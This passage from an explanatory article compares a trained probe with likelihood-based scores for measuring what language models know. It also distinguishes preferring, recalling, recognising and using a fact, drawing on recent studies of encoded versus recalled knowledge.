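| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
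| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | *3/8* | *2/8* | *5/8* | *8/8* |

The per-token score does worst here because "BMW Group" ranks above "Volvo" after adjusting for length. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best outward score. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of this size. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best outward score, so a plain likelihood test probably misses more of what a model knows than these percentages suggest.

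In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This limits what a model can gain by writing many answers and picking the best. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have been 32.0% if the candidates had always included the correct answer.

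### What a trained probe adds

A probe can use information that isn't reflected in the model's next-token probabilities. The usual objection is that the probe is trained, so its success may reflect what it learned from its training examples. It could learn which kinds of names tend to be right, or the probability the model assigns to each answer.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the training questions separate from the test questions. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe was a linear classifier, which limits how much it could learn by itself, and increasing the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, with the model's own wrong answers as negative examples, because otherwise it might have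 learned to detect the model's confidence instead of which answer was right.

These precautions make it unlikely that the probe learned the facts itself, since a classifier can't learn who wrote a particular book from questions about other books. It could still have learned to favor probable answers, because in training the correct answer was always the model's most probable reply and the wrong one came from random sampling. But a probe that only favored probable answers would not have ranked "Volvo Buses" first or picked out answers that the model never wrote.

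The comparison between the probe and the outward scores is less secure because only the probe was trained, on 2,000 labeled questions. The researchers define hidden knowledge as an internal score beating every possible outward score, but they tested only three outward scores. They left out PMI, which might have reduced the advantage of "BMW" over the rarer "Volvo Buses". The 40% gap is therefore better read as an upper estimate for this probe, although a better probe could widen it.

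### Four meanings of "know"

These measures disagree partly because they test different things that people call knowledge. The table separates four of these things, using the capital of Uganda as an example.

| Meaning | Example | Does a likelihood score measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring the right string | Gives "Kampala" a higher score than "Thimphu" | Yes, for the listed options and wording |
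| Recalling the fact unprompted | Writes "Kampala" when asked | Only indirectly |
| Recognising it in any wording | Accepts "Kampala" and "the city of Kampala", however the question is put | Only if evaluators score several wordings |
| Using it | Works out where Uganda's parliament meets | Barely |

A likelihood test measures whether a model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones, which can differ from whether it can recall the answer. In the BERT experiment, the model still preferred the right languages to the wrong ones after it had stopped naming languages at all. Passing a four-option test only requires a model to rank the answer above three others, while writing the answer requires it to rank the answer's first token above every other token in the vocabulary.

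Even strong models can fail to recall facts they have encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where a band first played and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

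Part of this gap arises because the standard for knowing a fact was harder to meet than the standard for encoding it. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded in one of two attempts, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. A model that answered each question correctly for 93% of facts, independently, would answer all four correctly for only 75%. Still, the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to write the answer and no worse when they had to pick it from options, which is direct evidence that a model can recognize an answer it fails to recall.

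Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that recall often fails at the start of the answer. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. In the English tests, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy. The cue gives away information, so some corrected answers may be guesses. For example, a model given "bott" as the start of an animal's name has little left to recall.

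The finding matters for likelihood scores because the per-token mean averages an improbable first token with the more predictable tokens that follow. In the first example in this article, "bottlenose dolphin" scored highest although its first token had a probability of 0.0002. A model with those probabilities would almost never write the answer, but the test counts the answer as known.

The usual cloze score doesn't show whether a model recognizes an answer however it is worded. The format tests one question with one wording of each answer, and the ParaEval results show that about one answer in ten can change when the wording does. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge more strictly, requiring the model to rank every correct wording above every wrong answer. Evaluators could apply this definition to base models without training a probe, by computing K from the likelihoods of several paraphrases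 of each option.

Likelihood scores are least suited to measuring whether a model can use a fact. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may complete "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" without connecting this pair to the word "capital", and that neither ability guarantees that it can say where the German parliament is. A question that requires two facts can test the use of facts to some extent, but a model scored on likelihoods can't write out the steps between them. Grading free answers, as Rathi and Radford did for health questions, tests this more directly, but it works only with models that can write a usable reply.
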